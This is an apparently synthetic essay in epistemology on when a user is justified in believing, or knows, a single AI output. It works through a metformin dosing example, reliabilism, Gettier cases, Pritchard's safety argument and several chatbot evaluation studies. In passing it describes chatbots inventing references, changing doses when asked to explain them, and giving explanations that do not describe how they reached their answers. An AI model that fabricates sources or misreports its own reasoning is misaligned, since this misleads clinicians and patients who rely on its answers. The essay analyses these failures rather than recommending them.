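# Justifying a single AI output to its user: general reliability and case-specific grounds

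## The two kinds of ground for believing an AI's answer

People who ask an AI system a question usually see the answer but not how the system produced it, and they have to decide whether to believe it. Two kinds of ground can support that decision. General reliability is the share of the system's outputs that are correct over a stated range of cases. A case-specific ground is a reason that bears on whether this particular output is correct. An output is one answer, score, classification or recommendation given on one occasion. The user is anyone who must decide whether to believe the output or act on it, including a patient or loan applicant whom it is about. Philosophers have long argued over how much a person needs before a true belief counts as knowledge (on a traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief), and AI systems have made that question a practical one.

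Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system for the highest safe daily dose of metformin for a patient with type 2 diabetes and weak kidneys. Metformin is the usual first drug for the disease, but the kidneys remove it from the body, and if it builds up it may cause lactic acidosis, a rare but serious excess of acid in the blood. The patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the standard measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, is 38 millilitres a minute, which counts as moderately reduced. The system answers 1,000 mg a day, which is correct, but the pharmacist doesn't know that yet.

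The supplier might tell her that the system answered 95% of a set of kidney-dosing questions correctly. This score measures general reliability, which is how often the system is right on questions like those in the set. It would be the same if the answer on her screen were wrong. She also needs to know what the score counts. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, gave the medication lists of 100 elderly patients to four chatbots in October 2024 and marked each of the 1,600 answers out of 21 points. Only 8 of the points depended on whether the dosing advice was correct and accurate, and most of the others were for completeness and references. ChatGPT's median of 76% in English is therefore not the share of its answers that were right. Three of the four chatbots also scored lower as kidney function got worse, and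 most of the patients had better kidney function than her patient, so an overall average is probably too high for her purpose.

Or the system might attach a confidence figure to the answer, say 90%. She then has an estimate of how likely this particular answer is to be correct, and she could treat it differently from an answer marked 60%. The figure is case-specific, but she can use it only if answers marked 90% turn out right about 90% of the time. This match is called calibration, and someone has to establish it from a long run of earlier answers. A label that never varies doesn't help with a single case. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) had six investigators put three difficult kidney cases to six freely available chatbots in the summer of 2025, and compared the antibiotic doses with the medical literature. Claude admitted uncertainty in all 18 of its responses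 and ChatGPT in none, while their doses scored 69% and 50% for agreement with the literature. Neither chatbot's uniform response would have helped a reader pick out the wrong doses.

She might instead get an account of why the system gave this number and not another, such as a list of the words in her question that weighed most, or a chain of arithmetic ending in 1,000. This account concerns the particular output, but it bears on whether the output is correct only if it is faithful, meaning that it truly describes what the system did, and if what the system did was a sound way to find a dose. Even faithfulness is not safe to assume. Hambrick and colleagues followed each answer by asking the chatbot to explain how it had reached its conclusion, and sometimes the chatbot changed the dose in its reply. Such an explanation can hardly describe how the chatbot reached the original dose.

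Finally, she might have a passage from a drug reference. Product information for a metformin medicine, available from the British regulator MHRA, lists a maximum daily dose of 1,000 mg for a GFR of 30 to 44. The European Medicines Agency's review, *Scientific conclusions*, gives the same limit for the more severe half of moderate kidney impairment and 2,000 mg a day for the milder half. Such a passage answers her question about the highest dose for a patient like hers, and it would support the figure equally well if a colleague had guessed it.

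The case-specific ground still depends on general reliability, though, in this case that of a different source. She hasn't read the studies behind the table, and she trusts it because drug regulators are usually careful. The ground is worth having anyway, because if the system had answered 2,000 mg, the row would still have shown 1,000 mg and she would have caught the mistake, which she couldn't have done from the test score.

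### Justification, access and opacity

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adopts a broad sense of justification, in which a belief is justified when the person formed it in the proper manner. A pharmacist is justified in believing the 1,000 mg figure if she got it from the table, but not if she believes it because it is a round number, even though the figure is correct.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be able to see what makes their way of forming a belief proper. Internalism is the view that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection, and externalism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the dispute with a case that the philosopher Laurence BonJour invented in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against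 his having this power. Through clairvoyance, he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that Norman's belief is not justified, because from Norman's own perspective it is no better than a hunch. Some externalists answer with more ordinary cases. In one from Amia Srinivasan, a young woman of Arab descent leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She is right and has picked up on real cues, but she cannot name any of them. Srinivasan holds that the woman knows her host is racist and is justified in believing it. Externalists who think a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it are called reliabilists.

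Externalism and internalism don't correspond to general reliability and case-specific grounds respectively. A pharmacist who has seen the test score is not in Norman's position, because she can cite the 95% when someone asks why she believed the answer, and an internalist can count that as a reason. A page of equations about how this patient's body clears the drug is case-specific, but if she cannot follow it, it gives her nothing to reflect on.

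For that reason, we call a ground user-accessible when the user can obtain, understand and weigh it with the time and skill they have. The metformin table is user-accessible to the pharmacist at a busy counter, but the studies behind it are not, even if every one of them is free to download. In one respect this standard is looser than the internalist one, because it includes a table she could open but hasn't, which is not yet available to her reflection. User-accessibility also depends on the person. The patient, who is a user too, may not know their own GFR.

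A system is opaque when a person cannot follow or survey its steps from input to output. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that the steps are opaque if the person responsible for the decision cannot survey them in time. The dose table is about as transparent as a procedure can be, since using it only requires finding the row and reading the number. A large language model, which produces text through an enormous number of numerical operations, is opaque to the pharmacist and largely so to its makers. Beisbart (2021) treats opacity as a matter of degree, according to how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method's results arise. That seems more useful, since a short formula with a few unfamiliar terms falls between the table and the language model.

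Durán uses "internal" and "external" justification differently from the older philosophical debate. He means internal or external to the algorithm, so he counts justification by transparency as internal, because it depends on surveying the algorithm's workings. The older debate is about what is internal to the believer, and a believer cannot discover the workings of an opaque algorithm by reflection.

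### Explaining, justifying and checking

Suppliers and critics often ask for "explanations" when they want one of three things: an account of why the system gave an output, reasons why the output is true, or a check of whether it is true. The pharmacist could have any one of these without the other two.

Suppose an engineer looks inside the system and finds that it halves the ordinary maximum of 2,000 mg whenever a question mentions weak kidneys. That explains the answer of 1,000 mg completely and faithfully, but it is a poor reason to believe the answer, because halving gives the right dose in only one GFR band, which happens to include this patient's 38. For a patient with a GFR of 50, the rule gives 1,000 mg where the table allows 2,000. For a patient with a GFR of 25, it still gives 1,000 mg, though the European Medicines Agency's *Use of metformin to treat diabetes now expanded* (2016)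 rules the drug out altogether at that level.

Someone can give the user reasons to believe the answer is true without explaining how the system works. A colleague might tell her that weak kidneys clear metformin slowly, that a build-up carries a risk of lactic acidosis, and that regulators therefore halve the maximum dose at this level of kidney function. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare this kind of justification to an appeals court, where the judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. They distinguish motivating reasons, which bring an action about, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. They are discussing whether decisions such as a patient's place in a transplant queue are morally acceptable, not whether a dose is correct, but the distinction carries over fairly easily.

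A check, finally, is something the user does whose result would have been different if the output were wrong. The hospital's prescribing software, for example, might hold a dose limit for each patient. If she enters 1,000 mg and the software accepts it, then enters 1,500 mg and the software refuses, she has some assurance that 1,000 mg is acceptable and that a much higher dose is not. She doesn't need to know why the limit is set there or how the AI system reached its answer. A passed check is also a reason to believe the answer, so checking and giving reasons overlap somewhat. But she can accept a reason without putting the answer to a test it could fail.

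Confusing the two kinds of ground can do harm. One case in the study by Hambrick and colleagues concerned a two-year-old on dialysis who weighed 10 kg and needed the antibiotic meropenem. In one run, Claude correctly calculated how fast the dialysis machine would clear fluid and applied standard equations to a published model of the drug, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day. The literature supports 80 to 120 mg per kilogram, or 800 to 1,200 mg for this child. A hurried reader would have seen a page of mostly correct mathematics alongside at most half the dose the child needed. ChatGPT used drug equations in 15 of its 18 responses, and the investigators judged them appropriate every time, yet its doses scored only 50% for agreement with the literature. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, used no such equations and scored 94%. The study collected only 18 responses per chatbot and tested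 free products from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that an answer can be wrong even when its working looks good.

Sometimes there is no agreed answer to check an AI's output against. In May 2026, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, asked four models to spot missing kidney-protecting drugs in 100 invented patients. Where the international guideline is clear, every model found at least 96% of the gaps, helped by prompts that spelled out some of the criteria. Twenty of the patients had kidney function so poor that the guideline makes no recommendation about starting one class of these drugs. The investigators counted the drug as missing in all twenty, using a rule they made up for the study. Grok 4.1 Fast flagged it in 85% of these patients, GPT-5.4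 in 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in 10% each. In all 48 instances where a model did not flag the drug, it gave a reason, such as dialysis or the danger of high potassium. Yeh and colleagues rightly warn against treating the low figures as errors, since the guideline does not settle these cases. A pharmacist might find the models' reasons sensible, but she would have no table in which to look up the correct answer.

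### Is reliability enough?

The first of two opposed theses is that well-established general reliability is enough to justify believing an output. In Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, where a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability has to be established by many indicators, including technical performance, the competence of the experts involved and the scrutiny of a research community, so one good test score is not enough. But none of these indicators needs to concern the particular output, and as worded, the definition doesn't require the user to know about them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is stricter about what the user must know. It holds that deferring to a system is rational when the system has been shown to be reliable, it fits the domain of the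 question and its limits are disclosed, and that a user who has seen no such demonstration is right to hold back.

The most persuasive examples for this thesis come from medicine. Babic and colleagues point out that people trust paracetamol because of trials and the institutions that oversee them, even though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. The comparison holds only up to a point, because a patient whose headache persists soon finds out that the tablet has failed, whereas a pharmacist given a wrong dose limit by an AI may not find out until the patient is ill.

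The second thesis is that the user also needs grounds for the particular output. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) holds that only internalist justification produces knowledge, and that a person with reflective knowledge understands why a claim counts as true. Hila says people who lack this understanding should fall back on assessing how trustworthy the source is. On this view, a pharmacist who passes on doses because of a 95% score would be transmitting correct information without knowing that it is correct. Hila's larger fear is that whole professions will settle for this and stop understanding their own subject.

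Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, urges similar caution for a much more practical reason. He argues that an individual deciding whether to believe a chatbot cannot use an overall percentage, because the rate of true answers shifts with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. This objection would mostly not apply to a narrow dosing tool that was frozen at one version and tested on thousands of kidney patients, and Magnus himself is content to believe a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock. Hila's objection would still apply to a dosing tool known to be right 99.9% of the time.

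How much the second thesis demands in practice depends on how much case-specific grounds help the user. If explanations and citations mostly make wrong answers look convincing, or if checking them takes the pharmacist longer than looking up the dose herself, then asking for them on every output does little good. The first thesis is open to a different objection: a success rate measured over thousands of patients may not hold for the patient with a GFR of 38.

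## When a user who believes a correct answer knows it

The pharmacist's AI system gave her the right dose for her patient, 1,000 mg of metformin a day. If she believes it, she has a true belief, but a lucky guess could also have given her one. On the justified true belief (JTB) account, a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls the idea that philosophers ever widely accepted this account something of a "convenient fiction", because it was mainly critics who spelled the account out. The account is still a useful starting point, since each condition can fail separately for someone using an AI system.

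### The conditions apply to the user

Whether 1,000 mg is the right limit depends on what metformin does in a patient with weak kidneys, not on whether anyone can prove it. If the system had answered 2,000 mg, the pharmacist could not have known that dose was safe, however good her reasons for trusting the system. So two pharmacists with the same evidence could differ in what they know, because one got a right answer and the other a wrong one.

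Belief here means outright belief, which is something like having settled the question. A pharmacist who thinks "probably 1,000, but I'll look it up" hasn't settled it, so she doesn't know the dose yet. She may be reacting sensibly to a system that is right 95% of the time.

A user's belief is justified only if it rests on her good reasons, though she need not have recited a defence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. She has a justification available, but her belief isn't justified. The same is true of a pharmacist who believes a system's answer because it sounds confident, without opening the regulator's dose table that the system attached. A case-specific ground doesn't help justify a user's belief if she never looks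 at it.

None of these conditions mentions the machine's state. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that large language models have no mental states, so they cannot hold beliefs or have justification for them, and that crediting them with human-like knowledge is a category mistake. If that is right, the chatbot doesn't know the dose, but the pharmacist may still know it, because the belief in question is hers. Pharmacists learn doses every day from printed tables, which have no beliefs either. Krzanowski and Lipińska themselves allow that language models can improve human thinking when people use them critically.

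Some philosophers would say that this asks too much. In a weak sense of "know", a true belief is enough. If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer may be the number who say "Vienna". A hospital applies roughly this standard when it audits only whether its staff give the right doses. The patient with a GFR of 38 is equally well off whether the pharmacist knows the dose or was just lucky. The difference matters more for the next patient, because luck is no reason to expect another right answer.

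### Learning from a source that believes nothing

But people wrote the dose table, and they presumably believed it. Perhaps people can learn from a statement only when someone who knows it is true vouches for it.

A 2008 case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes this hard to maintain. A creationist schoolteacher believes none of the theory of evolution, but she keeps this to herself and teaches the theory very well because it is her job. Her pupils come away with true beliefs about evolution, and it would be odd to deny that they know what they have learned. Lackey used the case to argue that listeners can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, agrees that the pupils can and should rely on what the teacher says. But he thinks they would rightly feel betrayed if they found out what she believes, and that she therefore isn't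 trustworthy as a person.

If the pupils know, then a source's lack of belief doesn't by itself stop its audience from knowing. But we can't simply treat a chatbot like the teacher, who is a good source because something other than her own opinion controls what she says. She knows what biologists think, she has to follow the syllabus, and someone would complain if she replaced a chapter with Genesis. A chatbot's user has reason to worry about whether anything controls its answers in a similar way. Training on human writing does so to some degree, which is presumably why chatbots are right as often as they are, but a plain chatbot doesn't check each answer against a textbook before the user sees it.

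Another question is what kind of source a user should take a chatbot to be. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant, whose testimony people evaluate for honesty as well as accuracy, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer, which people can check for calibration but not for sincerity. Petruzella observes that people ordinarily treat chatbots as informants. They argue with them, get frustrated by evasive answers, and take "You're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction. Pritchard thinks this is an error, because an informant has to present what they believe to be true. He argues that generative AI is not the kind of thing that could do so, and that it is more akin to a thermometer than to a liar.

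The thermometer is a better model than the colleague for deciding whether to believe a chatbot. Suppose the pharmacist types "Are you sure?" and the chatbot changes its answer to 500 mg. If a colleague did this, she would assume the colleague had remembered something, but if an instrument did it, she would have two conflicting readings and trust neither until she found out why. The chatbots that changed a dose when Hambrick and colleagues only asked them to explain it deserved the same distrust. The comparison is still too generous to chatbots in one way. A thermometer measures a single quantity, so a technician can test it over its whole range in an afternoon, but nobody can test a chatbot on every question it might be asked.

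### Right by luck

A user can meet all three JTB conditions and still, it seems, not know. The usual illustration is the stopped clock from Bertrand Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. In the version in *Knowing what knowing is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), a person walks past a wall clock, sees that it shows 9:12, and believes that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. A glance at an ordinary clock is as good a reason as anyone normally has for a belief about the time. Yet hardly anyone would say that the person knows the time, since the same glance a minute earlier or later would have misled them.

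Cases like this became a problem for the JTB account after *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) described two of them. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that anyone who correctly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion. Smith's false belief about Jones is justified, so his true conclusion is as well, but he does not know why it is true.

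AI systems can easily put users in Smith's position. The pharmacist's chatbot might support its answer of 1,000 mg by citing a kidney trial that doesn't exist, complete with authors, journal and year. The reference looks just like genuine ones she has seen, and she believes the dose because of the trial. The dose is correct. The eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a similar example, in which thirsty travellers head for a mirage of water and find real water under a rock at that spot.

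If, however, the pharmacist barely noticed the reference and believed the answer because the system scored 95%, the invented trial plays no part in her belief, and the question is again whether a score of 95% is enough. If she has heard that chatbots make up medical references, an AI error that Šekrst mentions in *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”*, she may not be justified in relying on a reference she hasn't opened. In that case she fails the third JTB condition, which explains why she doesn't know without any appeal to Gettier.

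For a second AI version, this time without invention, suppose a company trains and tests a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first hospital takes the sickest patients, and 90% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 10% at the second. Technicians at the first hospital put a small metal marker in the corner of every X-ray. The classifier outputs "pneumonia" when the marker is there and "clear" when it isn't. With equal numbers of X-rays from the two hospitals, it is right 90% of the time without using any information from the lungs.

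A doctor at the first hospital gets the output "pneumonia" for a patient who does have pneumonia. She has seen the 90% score, so she has a justified true belief by the standards of many people, including a reliabilist who requires only that the process be right most of the time. But the output would have been the same if this patient's lungs had been healthy. She is still better off than the person looking at the stopped clock, since nine in ten of the patients whose films have the marker are ill, so the marker does carry some information. She takes the output to be a finding about this patient's lungs, but it gives her only the hospital's average, which she could have had without the classifier just by knowing which hospital she works in.

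One early repair of the JTB account was to add that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This rules out knowledge for the pharmacist, who reasoned from a trial that doesn't exist. It rules out knowledge for the doctor only if she reasoned from the false claim that the classifier had examined the lungs, and many users have no view about how their software works. A well-known case shows the same gap. Henry drives through a county full of barn façades, which look exactly like barns from the road, and happens to look at the only real barn there. He believes it is a barn and infers this from no falsehood, but most people who hear the story judge that he doesn't know it. Like the doctor, he could easily have been wrong.

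### Pritchard's argument that trusting generative AI does not give knowledge

Philosophers have tried to turn "could easily have been wrong" into a condition on knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. The doctor fails this test, but so do people who seem to have knowledge. George, for example, can see his hands. If he had lost them he would notice, so he passes the test for "I have hands". But if a demon had taken his hands and given him the illusion of still having them, he would not notice, so he fails the test for "I am not a handless victim of a demon". It would be very strange to know the first and not the second. Most philosophers have therefore given up Nozick's condition, and many prefer one that Ernest Sosa put forward in 1999. A belief is safe if it is true in every situation that could easily have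 come about and in which the person holds it. George could not easily have met such a demon, so his belief that he is not its victim is safe. Henry's belief is not safe, because he could easily have looked at a fake barn instead.

In August 2026, Pritchard applied this idea to generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images. With his wider discussion of trust set aside, the argument is short:

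1. Knowledge requires safe belief.
2. Generative AI can be usually right and still easily wrong, so a belief that rests only on trusting it is not safe.
3. Therefore trusting generative AI alone is not a route to knowledge.

For the first premise, Pritchard relies mostly on a lottery example. Someone who has bought a ticket in a national lottery and believes, just from the odds, that it has lost is almost certain to be right. Even so, they don't know that it has lost, because only a few balls had to fall differently for the belief to be false. It would seem wrong, for instance, for a friend to tear up their ticket before the result is out just because it has almost certainly lost. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a respected newspaper does know, even though the newspaper may well be less reliable than the odds. If it misprinted the numbers once in ten thousand draws, that would still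 be far more often than a given ticket wins. Courts are uneasy about relying on statistics alone, perhaps for a related reason.

His other main example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails at every jump. He says that nobody would trust it, and that parachutists carry a reserve for the same reason, so that a jump could not easily end without an open parachute, rather than because the main one is unreliable. This example is less convincing than the lottery, where the odds are already as good as anyone could want. A reserve also makes failure much rarer. If each parachute fails once in a hundred jumps, and the failures are independent, both fail once in ten thousand. A person who cared only about the odds would therefore carry a reserve too, and would refuse to jump with a parachute that kills one user in a hundred.

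Some philosophers reject the first premise. Juan Comesaña imagines a Halloween party whose host wants to keep a man called Michael away. Judy stands at a corner giving guests correct directions, but if she sees Michael, the host will move the party. One guest nearly came in a lifelike Michael costume but chose something else. After Judy gives him directions, he seems to know where the party is, although if he had worn the costume, she would have taken him for Michael and he would have gone to the wrong house. Defenders of safety can answer that the costume situation is not close enough to count. They then have to explain how close is close enough, and Timothy Williamson, who accepts that knowledge is safe, says that we may sometimes have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe. If that is true for chatbots, calling their answers unsafe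 only restates the claim that users don't know, and can't be an argument for it.

Still, the first premise has plenty of support, and the second is the one about AI. Pritchard's evidence for the second is the familiar tendency of chatbots to fabricate facts or sources. He thinks these errors differ from those of human experts. An expert who makes a mistake was trying to be accurate, and a liar knows the truth and hides it. A chatbot that has made something up usually withdraws it as soon as the user objects, which fits neither pattern. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from the historian Johan Fredrikzon. The chatbot gives true answers by default because it was trained to imitate people who do, but nothing in how it works ties it to the truth, so it easily gives false answers too. He also points out that AI systems can describe one image correctly and fail on another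 that looks identical to a human. He limits the claim to present-day generative AI and leaves open that later systems might be safe.

### Whether a whole technology can be unsafe

This argument is about kinds of error and gives no error rates. Pritchard also defines safety as a property of a belief formed in a particular way, but his conclusion is about generative AI as a source of information in general. That conclusion follows only if a fabricated answer to one question shows that a correct answer to a different question could easily have been false.

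A chatbot's unreliability on some questions often doesn't mean that its correct answer to another could easily have been wrong. If someone asks a current chatbot for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", it would very probably have given the same answer on another day or to a differently worded question. This holds even though the same chatbot might invent a court case if asked about an obscure point of maritime law.

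He treats newspapers more carefully, claiming only that respected ones take great trouble over lottery results, so that a reader could not easily get a false result from one. The same newspaper may print a good deal that could easily have been wrong, such as an early casualty figure or a transfer rumour. If every false story made the whole paper unsafe, nobody could learn the lottery numbers from it, and his own example of knowledge would fail. So newspapers are safe on some subjects and probably not on others, and chatbots should likewise be judged subject by subject.

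He could reply that the newspaper has a separate procedure for lottery results, with someone who checks the digits, whereas a chatbot produces "Paris" and the invented court case by the same process. That difference is real, and it is a good reason to expect surprises from a chatbot. But safety depends on how easily an error could occur, and the cause of the error matters only as evidence of that. If a misprint in the newspaper is as likely as a fabrication by the chatbot, the reader is no safer with the newspaper, however conscientious its sub-editor is.

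The other possible reply is that users can't tell which questions a chatbot answers stably. This is often true, and it will matter a great deal to an internalist, but it doesn't help an argument from safety. A user with a safe belief meets the safety condition whether or not she can tell that the belief is safe. George's belief is safe because there are no demons, even though he knows nothing special about them.

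The nearby situations have to include ones where the user asks the same source a slightly different question, because looking only at the one claim the user believes can make a belief seem like knowledge when it isn't. Suppose a chatbot that is poor at arithmetic tells a child that 84 is not a prime number. That is true in every situation, so the child could not believe it and be wrong. But the child doesn't know it if the same chatbot could just as easily have said that 83 is not prime, which is false, and the child would have believed that too. How different the questions can be is a matter of judgement, but for the pharmacist they would surely include one about a patient with a GFR of 41 and probably not one about maritime law.

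### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google published on 24 November 2026, comes close to measuring this. It puts 544 easy questions to 18 models. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, and that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each.

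The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under the stricter rule. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models got full credit for only 18.6% of the families. The models had mostly shown that they could do the tasks, since the top five solved every family at least once, but they didn't do so every time.

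The gap resembles a measure of safety because repeats and variants are good candidates for nearby situations. Chatbots usually produce text partly at random, so a second run of the same question could very easily have happened in place of the first. So could a run with a slightly different wording or photograph. When a model gets fifteen answers right and one wrong, the single-try score counts a user who saw one of the fifteen as a success, even though that user, who has a true belief, came close to having a false one.

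The figures also show that a verdict on generative AI as a whole, rather than on the question asked, averages over differences in reliability between questions. If Astra's errors were spread at random over all its answers, a rate of 97.8% would give it sixteen correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978 multiplied by itself sixteen times). It got all sixteen right 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be bunched together. In the families it failed, about 29% of its answers were wrong (2.2 divided by 7.6), and in all the others none were. Most of these questions therefore got stable answers, while a small group got answers that could easily have gone the other way. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and that errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects, made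 up 73% of all wrong answers. Questions with images therefore went wrong about twice as often as text questions, if not more.

The 85.8% figure is not an estimate of the share of AI answers that are safe. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The questions are therefore much more likely to make a model fail than the ones people ordinarily ask, so the exam can show that fragile answers exist but not how common they are. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* suggests that the pattern isn't limited to these questions. It found that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often fail to repeat a success on tasks they can solve.

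Sixteen is also an arbitrary number, because the idea of safety doesn't specify how many attempts to make. A model with a 2% chance of error on each answer would pass a family about 72% of the time with sixteen attempts, but would fail about 87% of the time with a hundred. Even a long run of correct answers doesn't prove that an error couldn't easily happen.

Answers can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Someone who looked at Russell's stopped clock sixteen times within the minute when it was right would get sixteen identical, correct readings. Repeating a question doesn't help against this sort of luck. The variants can help, just as checking the clock an hour later would, but only if they change the thing that the answer wrongly depends on. The pneumonia classifier would keep giving the same output for new films of the same sick patient from the same hospital,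 so someone would have to cover up the marker to test whether the output depended on it.

Finally, people would not do well on such a test either. According to Faisal, human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, which is worse than the best models, even though a question stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four raters answered it correctly. If anything short of sixteen out of sixteen made a source unsafe, we could not gain knowledge from a colleague who counts the mugs, and few people would count as safe sources. That seems a good reason to hold chatbots to a lower standard too, or at least to the same standard as people.

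### Adding independent support

Pritchard's conclusion is narrower than his title. He denies that people can get knowledge solely by trusting generative AI, but accepts that they can if they combine it with independent support. He recommends staying alert to fabrications and being ready to check for them.

Alertness does little on its own. A pharmacist who reads the answer carefully and believes it because it looks fine would also have believed 500 mg if that had looked fine. Her support has to be something that would probably have stopped her from believing a wrong answer. Asking the same chatbot again can usefully show that an answer is unstable, but a consistently wrong chatbot will repeat its error. If she checks the regulator's table instead, her belief that the limit is 1,000 mg is about as safe as a belief about drug doses can be, although it now rests on the table, and the chatbot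 has only supplied a number to look up.

The supplier's test score is independent of the chatbot in the sense that people marked the answers. But if the lottery example is right, the score can't be the support that Pritchard has in mind. A ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket has lost, even when the odds that it has lost are millions to one, so it is hard to see how odds of nineteen to one could let the pharmacist know the dose. People who think general reliability is enough can deny that the lottery example shows this, or they can accept it and say that the pharmacist doesn't need to know the dose, so long as she is justified in believing it.

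## General reliability as a reason to believe

Even if the pharmacist doesn't know that 1,000 mg is the right limit, she may still be justified in believing it. The case for saying so is a short argument:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. The AI system is reliable on questions like hers.
3. She believes the limit is 1,000 mg because the system gave that answer.
4. So she is justified in believing it.

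Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that most reliabilists allow a reliable process to make some mistakes. A justified belief can therefore be false. A pharmacist who got one of the system's wrong answers would be just as justified in believing it as one who got a right answer.

The opening principle comes from a 1979 paper by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) treats as a turning point in the subject. Goldman noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people think poorly of, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, mostly lead to false beliefs, while the ones they respect, such as sight, memory and good reasoning, mostly lead to true ones. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliable the process that formed it is. He didn't specify exactly how often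 a process has to be right, only that it must be well over half the time but needn't be always.

Goldman had a separate principle for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. The inference must be of a kind that usually leads from truths to truths, and the beliefs it starts from must be justified. This matters for AI because reading an answer on a screen is quite different from seeing a tree. The pharmacist sees "1,000 mg" and concludes that the limit is 1,000 mg because she takes the system to be trustworthy. If that is an inference, and she has no good grounds for trusting the system, Goldman's principle doesn't justify her conclusion, however reliable the system is.

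### What makes an AI system reliable

The main task is to show that the system is reliable on questions like hers (deciding which questions count as "like hers" is known as the generality problem). Durán's computational reliabilism, which he and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations in 2018, is the fullest attempt to explain how to show this for AI. Durán calls a system reliable if it tends to be right over a suitable range of cases, so a lucky run of good answers isn't enough. The evidence for this tendency comes from what he calls reliability indicators. The table combines the indicators in his later work with the earlier list that Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*

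| Indicator | What people do | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Compare results with known solutions, and with data from experiments or past patients | The system computes properly and its results match the world, within a measured margin |
| Robustness analysis | Examine whether a result depends on the model's simplifications | The result is not a by-product of a poor simplification |
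| History of successes and failures | Look at how the same methods did in earlier systems | The methods have worked before, and the builders have avoided known mistakes |
| Expert knowledge | Have specialists help choose the data and settings and judge the outputs | People who know the subject have looked for errors that a programmer would miss |
| Links to existing science | Build established concepts and theories into the system | The system's categories mean something outside its own data |
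| Debate and replication | Let other researchers test and criticise the outputs | The outputs survive outside scrutiny, and people learn where they fail |

Test scores are the most familiar evidence of general reliability. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a score is probably close to the true success rate if the test questions are a random sample of those the system will face and nobody used them to build or choose the system. A score of 95% on 1,000 such questions will usually be within about a point and a half of the true rate, and on 100 questions within about four points. But developers who try twenty versions on the same test and keep the best will get an inflated score. A score also stops being a dependable estimate when the cases change, as they did when COVID-19 mutated and many of its early symptoms stopped being good predictors of the disease.

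Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough to justify believing an output. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network had an AUC of 0.954, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads this as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so with the true labels it had presumably found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contained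 no information about either.

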